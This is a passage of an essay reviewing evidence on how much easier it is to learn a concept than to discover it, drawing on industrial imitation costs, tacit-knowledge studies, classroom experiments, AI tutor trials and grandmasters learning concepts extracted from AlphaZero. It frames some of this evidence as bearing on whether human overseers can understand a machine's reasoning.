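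None of these ratios includes the work of explaining. Suppose teachers and authors have spent five million hours improving how they present calculus, and fifty million people have learned it. That adds six minutes per learner. If only a dozen people had ever wanted to learn calculus, the same work would have added more than 400,000 hours per learner, about twice what Newton and his predecessors spent in total. Nobody would have done that work, and the dozen would have had to learn from something like Leibniz's six pages.

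So the strong claim could be true of calculus for a well-schooled student with a good textbook, if the work of earlier mathematicians counts as part of the discovery. It is much less plausible for the first people to learn a new idea, even when they are experts. Mathematicians still sometimes take years to absorb a new proof. The 300 hours are also only enough to pass the course, and a student who passes may not be able to use calculus on an unfamiliar problem.

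### What firms spend to copy a product

Industry has financial accounts, which the history of mathematics lacks. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a study he published with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner in 1981. They collected figures on 48 new products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries in the northeastern United States, choosing both the firms and the products more or less at random. Other firms had already imitated 34 of the products. For the remaining 14, the innovating firm estimated what imitation would take.

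On average, imitation cost about 65 per cent as much as innovation and took about 70 per cent as long. But for about half the products, the cost ratio was either below 40 per cent or above 90 per cent, and for about one in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation. In many of these last cases, the innovator had know-how from long experience with related products, and its patents did not disclose that know-how. Mansfield says the high imitation costs were not due to the copies being better.

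These ratios are not ratios of learning to discovery, because they include a lot of spending that has little to do with knowledge. Mansfield and his colleagues counted everything from applied research to pilot plants, factory equipment and the start of marketing. An imitator who understood the product perfectly on the first day would still need a factory. Suppose that a share s of the innovator's costs is spending that the imitator must repeat in full, and that on everything else the imitator spends a fraction r of what the innovator did. Then:

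imitation cost / innovation cost = s + (1 − s) × r

If the ratio is 0.65 and s is 0.5, then r is 0.3. If s is 0.6, r falls to about 0.13. If s is 0.65, r is zero, which would mean that the imitator acquired the knowledge for nothing. Nobody can therefore recover r from the averages alone, because a ratio of 0.65 is consistent with both a fairly small gap between the costs of discovery and learning and an enormous one. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports that the share of the innovator's costs that went into research helped explain why the ratio differed so much between products, which fits the idea that the mix of costs matters.

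Mansfield's imitators also had no one to teach them, because their competitors had every reason to keep quiet, so they probably spent a good part of their money working out what the innovators already knew. Patents made little difference to the cost of imitation in most industries. The firms estimated that a patent raised it by a median of 11 per cent, and *Innovation Versus Imitation* (1991), a study of Swiss firms, also found that patents tend to increase the cost and time of copying. For two of the unpatented products in the American sample, a patent would have made copying cheaper, because the firm would have had to publish what it was keeping secret.

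Drugs were the exception, with a median increase of about 30 per cent. Mansfield says that without patents, an imitator could often have worked out a new drug's composition quickly and cheaply and started making it. Much as with the long list that has one right item on it, a firm may test thousands of compounds to find one that works, while a competitor needs only the formula. But a manufacturer can copy a drug without understanding why it works, so the low cost of copying is weak evidence that understanding it takes little effort.

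### When the owner wants to teach

Firms sometimes want to pass on what they know, for example when they build a factory abroad. Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, set out to measure the cost of doing so. He started from the economist Kenneth Arrow's suggestion that the cost of communication strongly influences how technology spreads around the world. He defined the cost of transfer as the value of the resources needed to move a given manufacturing technology successfully from a plant in one country to a plant in another. This measure fits explanation and learning together better than Mansfield's does, because the owner of the technology is helping.

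Economists had often treated the cost of such transfers as negligible. Eden, Levitas and Martinez (1997) review the later literature in *The Production, Transfer and Spillover of Technology* and say this is about right for knowledge that firms can write down. They say the cost can be substantial for tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and have trouble putting into words, although it falls when the same parties make repeated transfers. Someone copying tacit knowledge has to partly rediscover it by repeating some of the experience that produced it.

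The review also shows why it is hard to infer these costs from what firms do. Firms prefer to transfer technology to wholly owned subsidiaries, and two opposite explanations predict this preference. Older theories attribute it to knowledge being so easy to copy that firms must keep it within the company, while newer ones attribute it to knowledge being so hard to teach that only a closely affiliated firm can learn it at a reasonable cost.

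The cost of a transfer also depends on the recipient. In papers from 1989 and 1990, the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used the term absorptive capacity for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows about related subjects, and that firms build it partly by doing their own research. If so, a laboratory that never invents anything may still pay for itself by letting the firm understand what others invent. Consistent with this, Mansfield notes that firms and countries that spend relatively heavily on research tend to be quicker to take up technology developed elsewhere, though richer or better-run firms might do both anyway.

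Like the student's earlier schooling, a firm's absorptive capacity is paid for in advance and left out of the measured cost. A chemical company can copy a rival's plastic in a year because it has employed chemists for decades, but the cost of the copy doesn't include their past salaries. A furniture company would have to hire and train chemists first. Mansfield's figures therefore measure what copying costs firms that were already able to do it, and they probably understate what it would cost an outsider.

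### The laser builders

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of carbon dioxide laser, the TEA laser, and found that good written instructions were not enough even for able, well-prepared people. He recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that the journals contained very good information about how to build one, but nobody got it to work without spending time in a laboratory that already had a working laser. His book *Changing Order* (1985) also reports from this research that nobody succeeded with only a "middle man" to ask, meaning someone who had not built a working laser himself.

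One simple thing they were missing was that the wire from a large capacitor to the upper electrode had to be short, because a long wire has too much inductance, meaning that it resists rapid changes in current. The circuit diagram was correct but didn't show how long the wire should be, so a builder who had only the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the wire would be too long. A builder who had seen a working laser would copy the metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode.

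Someone who knows about the wire can explain it in a sentence, as Collins does in the interview, so the concept was easy to learn once somebody had stated it. But the people with working lasers didn't know it needed stating. A visit got around this because visitors could copy the frame without knowing what it was for. I think the difficulty was mainly in explaining the concept, and only secondarily in learning it.

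*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a result that took much longer to copy. Physicists in Moscow had measured how slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal loses energy, and nobody in the West repeated their result for about twenty years. Collins thinks this was partly because Western groups lacked tacit knowledge. The Russians hung the crystal from a silk thread greased with pig fat, and the exact technique was too subtle to describe. A group from Glasgow succeeded only after its members had visited Moscow and one of the Russians had come to Glasgow. Unlike the length of a wire, this skill may be impossible to put into words, in which case better writing would have helped only a little.

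The laser builders could tell when they had failed, because a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. But when Collins later studied early gravitational-wave detectors, he found that the scientists disagreed about whether a good detector should be detecting anything, so they couldn't use the results to settle who had copied one correctly. A learner in that position may not find out that an important part of the explanation is missing.

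### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

Much of the difference between a ratio of 1.5 and a ratio of 1,000 comes from what people counted. Mansfield compared one firm's project with another's and left out the earlier science that both relied on. The equivalent for calculus is to count only Newton's own 5,000 hours, which gives a ratio of 17, or about three if schooling is included for both Newton and the student. Mansfield's figures also include the cost of factories, which pushes the ratio towards one, whereas a student of calculus needs almost no equipment. An imitator also has to work from the finished product, while the student has a book written to teach her.

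The knowledge itself may also differ. The rules of calculus are few and apply to any smooth curve, so one explanation covers many cases. A manufacturing process often depends on hundreds of details that have little to do with one another. Learning these takes time even from a willing teacher, and learning one doesn't help much with the next.

The choice of examples also makes calculus look more typical than it is. Schools teach ideas that are useful and that most pupils can learn in the time available. Suppose researchers make 100 discoveries, each taking 5,000 hours. Ten of them take a student 50 hours to learn, thirty take 500, and sixty take 5,000. If a school can spare at most 300 hours for any one idea, only the first ten reach the curriculum. Someone who looks at the curriculum will conclude that discovery takes 100 times as long as learning, although for most of the discoveries the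 two take equally long. These numbers are invented, and schools also choose ideas for their usefulness, but any limit on teaching time will bias the examples in this direction.

Mansfield's sample avoids this bias, because he chose products without regard to how easy they were to copy and kept the 14 that nobody had copied, but it has others. Firms that tried to imitate a product and gave up don't seem to appear in the figures, which would make copying look cheaper than it is. The sample may also be missing some of the ideas that are easiest to copy, because a firm may never launch a product that it expects rivals to copy at once. That would make copying look more expensive than it is. The firms told Mansfield that they would not have introduced about half of their patented innovations without patent protection, and most of those were drugs. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

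## Classroom and laboratory experiments on being told and finding out

Education researchers can compare being told a concept with discovering it. They teach the concept to a randomly chosen half of a group of learners and leave the other half to work it out. If the halves are large enough, any big difference between them afterwards comes from how they learned. These comparisons are on a smaller scale than historical discoveries such as the invention of calculus, which nobody can rerun with different people.

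### Instruction against discovery

Klahr and Nigam, in *The Equivalence of Learning Paths in Early Science Instruction* (2004), made this comparison with 112 children aged eight to ten. The concept was to test whether something makes a difference by changing only that thing. Each child had two ramps and could choose the steepness, surface and length of each, and which of two balls to roll down it. A child who compares a golf ball on a steep, smooth ramp with a rubber ball on a shallow, rough one can't tell what made the golf ball roll further.

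For half the children, an instructor set up good and bad experiments and explained why each one did or didn't isolate a cause. The other half kept designing their own experiments, without explanation or feedback. Each child then designed four experiments alone. Excluding eight children who knew the method from the start, 40 of the 52 who received instruction (77 per cent) got at least three right, compared with 12 of the 52 who didn't (23 per cent).

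If a child who failed could repeat the session with the same chance of success each time, she would need an average of 1.3 sessions with instruction and 4.3 without it. Discovery would then take a little over three times as long as learning from instruction. The true ratio may well be higher, because some of these children might never have found the method alone.

This is nowhere near a thousand, but a classroom discovery is far easier than an original one. The experimenter told the children which variable to investigate and gave them equipment with only four variables, each with two settings. Adults had also picked a concept that they knew children could grasp. An original discoverer often doesn't know whether there is anything to find. We therefore can't use these experiments to estimate how large the gap is for original discoveries. They are better evidence on whether people who were told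 something understand it as well as people who found it out.

A week later, a second experimenter asked every child to criticise two science-fair posters about badly designed experiments. This tests whether the children could judge someone else's work, which is the level of understanding an overseer needs. Few classroom studies include such a test. The last two rows below are averages calculated from the four rows above them.

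| Group | Children | Valid criticisms per child | Leaving out those about controlling variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, learned the method | 40 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Instruction, didn't learn it | 12 | 8.2 | 5.4 |
| No instruction, found the method | 12 | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| No instruction, didn't find it | 40 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Everyone with instruction | 52 | 11.5 | 7.0 |
| Everyone without instruction | 52 | 10.2 | 6.6 |

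Klahr and Nigam found no statistically significant difference in how well children criticised posters between those who learned the method from an instructor and those who found it themselves, and concluded that what children learn matters more than how they learn it. With only 12 children in the second group, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. More seriously, the children who learned the method may have been more able to begin with, and more able children would criticise posters better anyway. The fair comparison is between all the children who received instruction and all those who did not, because they were assigned to those groups at random. That difference is small, and scores varied so much from child to child that it could easily be due to chance. Instruction more than tripled the number of children who could apply the method, but there is little evidence here that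 it made them better at criticising posters.

Kuhn and Dean (2005) also object that Klahr and Nigam did not report whether the children went on using the method in situations that called for it. An earlier experiment by Chen and Klahr partly answers this. Children who had received instruction still did better than others on a test of experimental design seven months later. But children taking such a test know they are supposed to design an experiment, so the result doesn't show whether they would use the method unprompted in everyday life.

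The advantage of instruction also appears in many other studies, though it is usually smaller. *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* (Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues, 2011) pooled 580 comparisons from 108 studies in which some learners received explicit instruction and others had no guidance or feedback. Instruction was ahead by 0.38 standard deviations, so the average learner with instruction did better than about 65 per cent of those without it. The advantage was 0.39 in science but only 0.16 in mathematics. It was 0.67 in leading journals and practically zero in unpublished work, so the published record may exaggerate it. We can't calculate from these figures how many times faster instruction is, because they measure how much people learned, not how long they would have needed to reach the same level.

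Alfieri and colleagues' second analysis covered 56 studies of guided discovery, in which learners get help such as feedback, hints or requests to explain their reasoning. These learners did better than the comparison groups by 0.30 standard deviations. But some people in the comparison groups had only a textbook or no teaching, so this doesn't show that guided discovery is better than a good explanation.

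### What worked examples teach

In the first of these analyses, the advantage of instruction was 0.63 when students studied worked examples (complete solutions to problems), compared with 0.28 when they only received explanations. Sweller and Cooper began this line of research in 1985 with experiments on algebra students. They suspected that novices learn slowly by searching for solutions, because searching doesn't help them recognise which steps solve which kinds of problem. Studying examples took considerably less time than solving the same problems. In their fifth experiment, according to Matuschak's notes on *The Use of Worked Examples*, one group studied examples for as long as another solved problems, and the first group later solved similar problems in about half the time, with a fifth as many errors.

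The benefit disappeared when the test problems had even a modestly different structure. A student who has studied how to solve ax + b = c might be no better than anyone else at a(x + b) = c. Sweller and Cooper concluded that novices know algebra as a limited number of patterns, and may need a lot of practice on varied problems to extract the general rules. The students had therefore learned a procedure faster, but had not yet learned a concept they could apply elsewhere.

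Worked examples seem to be reliably useful in school mathematics generally. Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, found an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations across 55 studies. They also found that examples helped less when students were prompted to explain the steps to themselves. This is surprising, because Alfieri and colleagues count requests for explanation among the things that help. Perhaps students who are working hard to follow an example have no attention left for explaining it.

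### Trying the problem before the lesson

Learners may get more from an explanation if they have already tried and failed to solve the problem. The education researcher Manu Kapur calls this productive failure. In one of his classroom studies, ninth-graders in Singapore tried to invent a measure of how consistent several football strikers were from year to year. A teacher then discussed their attempts and taught them the standard deviation. Other students had the lesson first and then did problems. The two groups calculated standard deviations about equally well, but the students who had tried first did better on questions about what the standard deviation means and on new kinds of problems.

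Tanmay Sinha and Kapur pooled 166 such comparisons from 53 studies in 2021 and found that students who tried first did better by 0.36 standard deviations. The advantage was up to 0.58 when teachers kept closely to Kapur's design. These numbers call for some caution, because Sinha and Kapur looked for studies among papers that cited Kapur's own work, and about half of the comparisons were not true experiments. When they adjusted for unpublished results, their estimate rose to 0.87. Such adjustments usually lower an estimate, so the unadjusted figure seems safer.

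A course at ETH Zurich provides weaker support. *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021) reports that about 60 per cent of students chose to attempt problems before five key lectures each semester, and that their success rate was 20 per cent higher than the usual 55 per cent. But students who volunteer for extra work are probably keener than the rest.

These results are consistent with Klahr and Nigam's. Sinha and Kapur found that instruction first worked better for children in second to fifth grade and for general skills that don't belong to one subject. Klahr and Nigam taught a general skill to third- and fourth-graders. Sinha also told Tech & Learning that instruction first works equally well for learning to compute a standard deviation, but trying first is better for understanding why the steps work or for using them in a different context.

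The students who tried first also didn't discover the concept, and nearly all of them needed the lesson. The attempt seems to have helped mainly by showing them the limits of their own ideas. The time they spent failing is part of the time it took them to learn, and a student who skips it may spend less time but understand less. Koedinger describes the underlying choice as one between giving more help, which reduces a student's mental load, and giving less, which creates useful difficulty. He and his colleagues have listed 30 ways in which lessons can vary, so one answer is unlikely to suit them all.

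### What students can do after a calculus or physics course

Most of these experiments test students soon after a short lesson. The mathematicians John Selden, Alice Mason and Annie Selden wrote five problems to find out what students could do after a whole calculus course. The problems needed only standard methods but didn't look like anything in the textbook. One was to find a solution of 4x³ − x⁴ = 30 or explain why there is none. A student can answer it by finding the highest value of 4x³ − x⁴. The rate of change is 12x² − 4x³, which is zero at x = 0 and x = 3. The highest value is 27, at x = 3, so the expression never reaches 30 and there is no solution. Calculus students often find maximum values, but this problem looks like algebra and there is no reference to a maximum in its wording.

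In their first study, published in 1989, none of 17 students with a C in calculus solved a single problem. In the second, in 1994, two-thirds of 19 students with an A or a B solved none. In the third, in 2000, more than half of 28 students who had gone on to differential equations solved none. The samples were small, but missing knowledge doesn't easily explain the results, because many of the students could carry out the separate steps on a routine test.

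How much effort calculus takes to learn depends on what counts as understanding it. For a good student, 300 hours is more than enough to learn to differentiate a function on request. But the usual course was too short for most of the A and B students to learn to recognize when an unfamiliar problem calls for a derivative, and further courses didn't reliably make up the difference. An overseer would mostly need this second ability, because they would have to work out which concept exposes a flaw in a machine's argument without being told.

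Physics teachers have found a similar gap. The Force Concept Inventory is a multiple-choice test that requires no calculation. One question asks about the forces when a large truck hits a small car. The two push on each other equally hard, but many students who can recite Newton's third law answer that the truck pushes harder. The physicist Richard Hake (1998) collected results on this and similar tests from 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students. For each course he worked out what share of the possible improvement the class had achieved:

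gain = (average after the course − average before) / (100 − average before)

In Hake's data, the average gain, measured as a share of the possible improvement, was 0.23 in 14 traditional lecture courses and 0.48 in 48 courses where students discussed questions and got immediate feedback. A class that began at 40 per cent would therefore end at about 54 per cent with lectures and 69 per cent with interactive teaching. Lecturers sent Hake their own results, and those whose new methods had failed may not have reported them. However, active learning also improved performance across science, engineering and mathematics in a meta-analysis by Freeman (2014).

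Interactive teaching still includes a lot of explanation, but it also gives students a chance to discover their misunderstandings while they can still correct them, much like the lock whose switches click one at a time. Physicists have been explaining this material for three centuries, yet even the interactive courses achieved only about half of the possible improvement.

### Why a clear explanation can fail

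One reason is that people can think about only a few related things at once. Graeme Halford and colleagues (2005) asked 30 people with experience of statistics to interpret graphs in which several variables interacted. For example, how much people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones might depend on the flavour, and the effect of flavour might depend on the icing. Participants did worse with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than guessing. Halford and colleagues concluded that four interacting variables are about the most people can process.

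People get around the limit by combining variables. A driver thinks of speed as one quantity, although it relates distance to time, and this leaves room to think about how speed affects braking. While she does so, she can't also think about how distance and time make up speed. A good explanation often consists of finding such combinations, which is partly why explanations take work to produce. If a machine's concept involved eight variables that all affected one another, someone would have to group them before a person could grasp it, and every grouping might leave out something important.

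Learners may also start with a belief that conflicts with the explanation. John Clement (1982) asked engineering students to draw the forces on a tossed coin on its way up. Apart from air resistance, the only force is gravity, but most students added an upward force from the hand. Most still did so after a university course in mechanics, where they had presumably heard more than once that motion doesn't need a force to keep it going.

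Old beliefs can persist even in people who give the right answer. Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel (2012) asked 150 college students to judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as they could. The students were slower and less accurate when science and childhood intuition disagreed. They took longer to agree, for instance, that the Earth goes around the Sun than that the Moon goes around the Earth. The science they had learned seems to have competed with their earlier ideas instead of replacing them. This could matter for an overseer who has to judge quickly or under pressure.

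Learning from an explanation is hardest when the learner's concepts don't match the ones in it. The psychologists Marianne Wiser and Susan Carey studied the writings of seventeenth-century experimenters in Florence who used thermometers but did not distinguish heat from temperature. Suppose one of them hears that a bathtub of warm water contains more heat than a cup of boiling water. If "heat" means to him what a thermometer measures, the sentence is plainly false. Defining heat as energy wouldn't help, because he would also need the concept of energy. He has to split one concept into two, and revise many beliefs that used the old one, before he can learn anything from the sentence. Malfatti's account of understanding, in which a new fact has to fit into a web of beliefs, may explain why this takes so long.

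### Whether people can learn really new concepts

Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that nobody can learn a really new concept. He says that learning a concept means guessing what it is and testing the guess against examples. Someone learning the word "green" might guess that it applies to things of a certain colour. But she can only make that guess if she can already think about that colour, in which case she already has the concept and is only learning its name. Fodor accepts that people can build new concepts by combining old ones, such as "bachelor" from "unmarried" and "man". He also accepts that a person could acquire a concept in some other way, such as from a knock on the head, but he doesn't call that learning.

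The argument closely matches the mathematical theory of teaching, in which the right rule is also already among the learner's hypotheses. It is a good objection to the view that this theory describes all learning. It is less convincing as a claim about people, because every infant would need to have the basic materials for "electron" and "derivative".

In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), Carey replies that people can learn new concepts by a process she calls bootstrapping. Her main example is counting. Many two-year-olds can recite the words from "one" to "ten", but only as a list, like the words of a nursery rhyme. Such a child hands over one toy when asked for one, but a handful when asked for any other number. Some months later she learns what "two" means, and later "three". Then, usually after she turns three, she notices that moving one word along the list corresponds to adding one object,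 and she can give the right number of toys for any word she can count to. On Carey's account, the list served as a placeholder, a set of symbols the child could use before she knew what they meant, and the concept of number she ended up with was not a combination of concepts she already had.

Critics doubt the last step. Fodor objected that the child couldn't notice the correspondence without already being able to think about adding one. Lance Rips and colleagues (2006) pointed out that her experience fits a number system that starts again after some point just as well as it fits ours, so her idea that the numbers keep going must come from somewhere else. I think Carey gives a good description of what children do, but these objections show that she hasn't fully explained how they do it.

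In either case, counting shows that a new concept can take a long time to learn even when the explanation is very short. Adults repeat the explanation patiently, yet a child needs a year or more to get from reciting the number words to understanding them. Inventing numbers is still much harder. The Pirahã people of Brazil have no words for exact numbers, so a lifetime of handling objects evidently doesn't lead everyone to invent them. The weak claim therefore seems to hold even for a concept that changes how the learner thinks.

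### AI tutors of familiar material

A tutor that adapts to each learner should be able to prevent some of these failures, and researchers have begun to test whether AI systems can do this for ordinary school and university subjects. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 194 physics students at Harvard. Over two weeks, each student learned one topic at home from an AI tutor and another in class, through active teaching of the kind Hake favoured, which was already better than lectures. The median improvement with the tutor was more than twice that in class, and students typically spent 49 minutes with it, compared with an hour in the classroom. The tests came straight after the lessons and covered the material in them, so they don't show whether students could have solved problems like the Seldens' or would have remembered the material a month later.

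The instructors had also written step-by-step solutions for the AI tutor to work from. They had already done much of the explaining, and the tutor adapted it to each student.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that an AI system can also make learning worse. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with a plain chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, the hints having been written with teachers' help, or with only their books and notes. During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and students with the hint-giving version scored 127 per cent higher. All of them then took an exam without help. Students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as that group.

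Many students had apparently used the plain chatbot to get answers, but they didn't think they had learned less. Their practice scores and their own impressions were both misleading, and the harm showed up only on a test without help. An overseer who feels she understands a machine's reasoning as the machine explains it could make the same mistake. The hint-giving version greatly improved practice scores and avoided the harm, but it produced no measurable gain on the exam.

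In late 2025, Google and the tutoring company Eedi reported a smaller British trial that came closer to measuring transfer. In the trial, 165 secondary-school students discussed their mathematical mistakes online with either a human tutor or Google's LearnLM model. Human tutors checked each of the model's messages before sending it. Students who had worked with the model then solved 66 per cent of new problems on the next topic, compared with 61 per cent for those who had worked with human tutors. The difference is small and the trial was exploratory. The tutors could also check the messages only because they already understood the mathematics.

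## Experiments in which machines taught people new strategies

The AI tutors in those trials taught physics and mathematics that people had long understood. To test whether a machine can teach people something new, researchers need a machine with knowledge its pupils lack and a way to tell whether they have learned it. Chess and Go offer both. Programs have played these games better than any person for years, and a player who has learned something from a program should find better moves in positions she hasn't seen before.

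### Finding concepts inside AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach grandmasters some of the concepts used by AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. AlphaZero does not express its knowledge in words, so the researchers first had to find concepts in its internal computations.

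AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search. The network estimates who is winning in a position and which moves are promising. The search uses these estimates to explore many continuations and choose the line of play that looks best. Each layer of the network turns the board into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues relied most on a layer whose list has 16,384 numbers. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a set of weights on these numbers, which they call a concept vector, and that the weighted sum shows how strongly the concept is present in a position. This method misses any concept that the network stores in a more complicated way.

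Schut and colleagues started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, chose different moves. The stronger version probably chose differently because of something it had learned late in training. For each position, they took from the search the line of play that AlphaZero chose and several worse lines that branched off from it at different points. They then looked for the smallest set of weights that gave the chosen line a higher score than the rejected lines at every step. For example, if the 512th number was always higher in the chosen line and the others varied without a pattern, all the weight would go on the 512th number. For plans that aim to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the comparison.

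To check the method, the researchers used it on concepts that already have names and tested the resulting vectors on new positions. The scores were in the right order about 99 per cent of the time for simple facts about which pieces were present, 92 per cent for strategic themes, and 76 per cent for features that Stockfish, another chess program, uses to evaluate positions. When the researchers shifted the network's internal numbers towards a strategic concept, AlphaZero could get better at puzzles on that theme, so the network was evidently using the concept.

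Many of the new vectors were useless, because they described a familiar idea or fitted only one position. Schut and colleagues kept a vector only if an earlier version of AlphaZero that lacked the concept could learn it from examples and use it on new ones. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the vectors. They then compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games, and kept a vector only if patterns in AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than patterns in the human games did. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

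The grandmasters therefore studied concepts chosen partly for being easy to teach, so their results don't show how teachable the rest of AlphaZero's knowledge is. We also can't conclude that the rest is unteachable, because many of the rejected vectors may not have been concepts. The novelty filter could pass an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to use, because it compares the games that people and AlphaZero have played.

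### What four grandmasters learned

For each remaining concept, Schut and colleagues picked positions that illustrated it well and turned them into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution. They gave the puzzles to Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who are among the best players in the world. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts in words, so the players had to work out what the examples had in common.

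| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Number of puzzles this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0 of 12, then 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4 of 12, then 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3 of 12, then 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 of 16, then 7 of 16 |

All four improved, but by only five, three, two and one puzzles. Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 52. If the two sets of puzzles were equally hard and each answer was independent of the others, chance would produce a difference this large only a few per cent of the time. But Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty and quality, so the sets may not have been equally hard.

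A bigger problem is that the preprint reports no comparison group. After the second stage, every player knew that the expected answers came from AlphaZero and were often moves a person would find unnatural. A grandmaster could have done better on the new puzzles just by looking harder for such moves, without learning any concept. A second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have shown how much of the improvement came from looking harder. Schut and colleagues made that comparison when they taught the concepts to a network, but not when they taught people. The version published in PNAS, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes the human study as preliminary and the result as a proof of concept, which seems right.

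The players' comments are some evidence that they learned more than a general preference for unusual moves. One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In a practice puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, inviting the opponent to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the natural square. The pawn's advance weakens the enemy king, and in one line it allows White to sacrifice the queen. After seeing these calculations, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and explained what the pawn's advance had changed. This player solved none of the four practice puzzles on the concept and two of the four new ones.

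Another concept involved giving up material for more space and more active pieces. In one practice puzzle, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move but missed part of the plan behind it. In a later puzzle, the same player considered AlphaZero's move but rejected it because the opponent had a reply that seemed to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues conclude that this player probably didn't learn the concept. They suggest that people give more weight than AlphaZero does to things like bringing the king to safety early, and that this concept may need more examples.

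The grandmasters also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but then chose a different one. Perhaps their usual strategies interfered, much as childhood beliefs about the Sun and the Moon slowed down the college students who knew those beliefs were false. The scoring may understate how well the players did, since it counted a different move of equal strength as wrong.

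The gap between discovery and learning here is smaller than it looks from the number of games and puzzles. AlphaZero played tens of millions of games against itself, and each grandmaster studied 12 or 16 solved puzzles. But AlphaZero learned the whole of chess from those games, and the grandmasters had spent most of their lives on it before the study began. According to Schut and colleagues, the concepts often combined familiar ideas in ways that break the usual human rules. This means the players already had nearly all the prerequisites, whereas a club player might have learned nothing from the same puzzles.

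Most of the researchers' effort went into explaining concepts AlphaZero had already learned. They can reuse the extraction method for other concepts in the program, which spreads the work over many lessons. Reusing it would be more difficult in a field where solutions are harder to check than in chess.

### Go players since AlphaGo

Professional Go players have been learning from machines in much larger numbers. In 2016 AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and comparable programs later became available to everyone. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used such a program to assess 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play rose significantly after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more moves that had never appeared in earlier games, and these new moves were more likely than before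 to be good. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues (2025) studied about 750,000 professional moves and found the largest improvement early in the game and among younger players.

It is unclear how much of this improvement reflects understanding. Every game of Go starts from an empty board, so a player can memorise a program's opening moves without knowing why they work. Later positions are nearly always new, so improvement there is better evidence that players learned something they can apply. The essayist Henrik Karlsson reports that Shin and colleagues traced about 40 per cent of the improvement to moves that players could have memorised, and the rest to moves that differed from the program's choice. If so, much of the improvement carried over to new positions.

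Some of the ideas may also be less new than they seemed. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, cite research suggesting that some recent changes in opening play look less alien when compared with the game's history. There was no control group of professionals without access to the programs, so other changes in training could explain part of the improvement, but the timing makes the programs the most likely cause.

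### Passing a machine's strategy from person to person

Brinkmann and colleagues ran an experiment with a comparison group, in which they asked 1,155 people to choose routes through small networks. Each route had ten moves, and each move lost up to 50 points or gained up to 400. The best strategy was to accept early losses, because only those losses led to the moves worth 400 points. People tend to avoid losses even when accepting them would bring larger gains later, so the researchers expected few to find this strategy.

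The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen populations were entirely human. In the other fifteen, three players in the first generation were machines, which practised on 1,000 networks in the time people took for six. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched and copied that player's moves on a network, then tried the same network themselves. They knew that some earlier players might be machines, but not which ones. The networks kept changing, so remembering a particular route didn't help.

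Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations found the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, about 90 per cent of the first people who could choose a teacher chose a machine. In nine of the fifteen mixed populations, people were still using the machines' strategy in the last generation, three generations after anyone had last watched a machine play. In the other six, at least one person learned the strategy, but it later died out.

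Between 30 and 50 per cent of the people in each later generation of the mixed populations also described the strategy in their own words, so they were not only copying moves. That is roughly 200 to 300 times the rate of discovery in the all-human populations, where one person in 600 found it. This ratio probably exaggerates the difficulty of discovery, because most of those 600 people had just watched someone play the ordinary strategy, which may have discouraged them from looking for a better one. The task was also designed to exploit a known human weakness, and anyone who overcomes it can explain how in a sentence, which is not true of most discoveries.

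The benefit faded as the strategy passed from person to person. The mixed populations were ahead by about 405 points in the generation that learned directly from machines, but only 229 points three generations later. Participants wrote down their strategies, but nobody in the next generation saw these descriptions. Players could watch the right moves without noticing that the early losses were deliberate, and a written explanation might have made this clear.

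Brinkmann and colleagues then built a simulation in which they could independently vary how hard a strategy was to discover and how hard it was to pass on. As in the experiment, there were five generations of eight players. Each simulated player used a random strategy, a short-sighted one or the best one, and could discover a better strategy or learn one from the previous generation. Machines, which appeared only in the first generation, were 1,000 times as likely as people to make a discovery.

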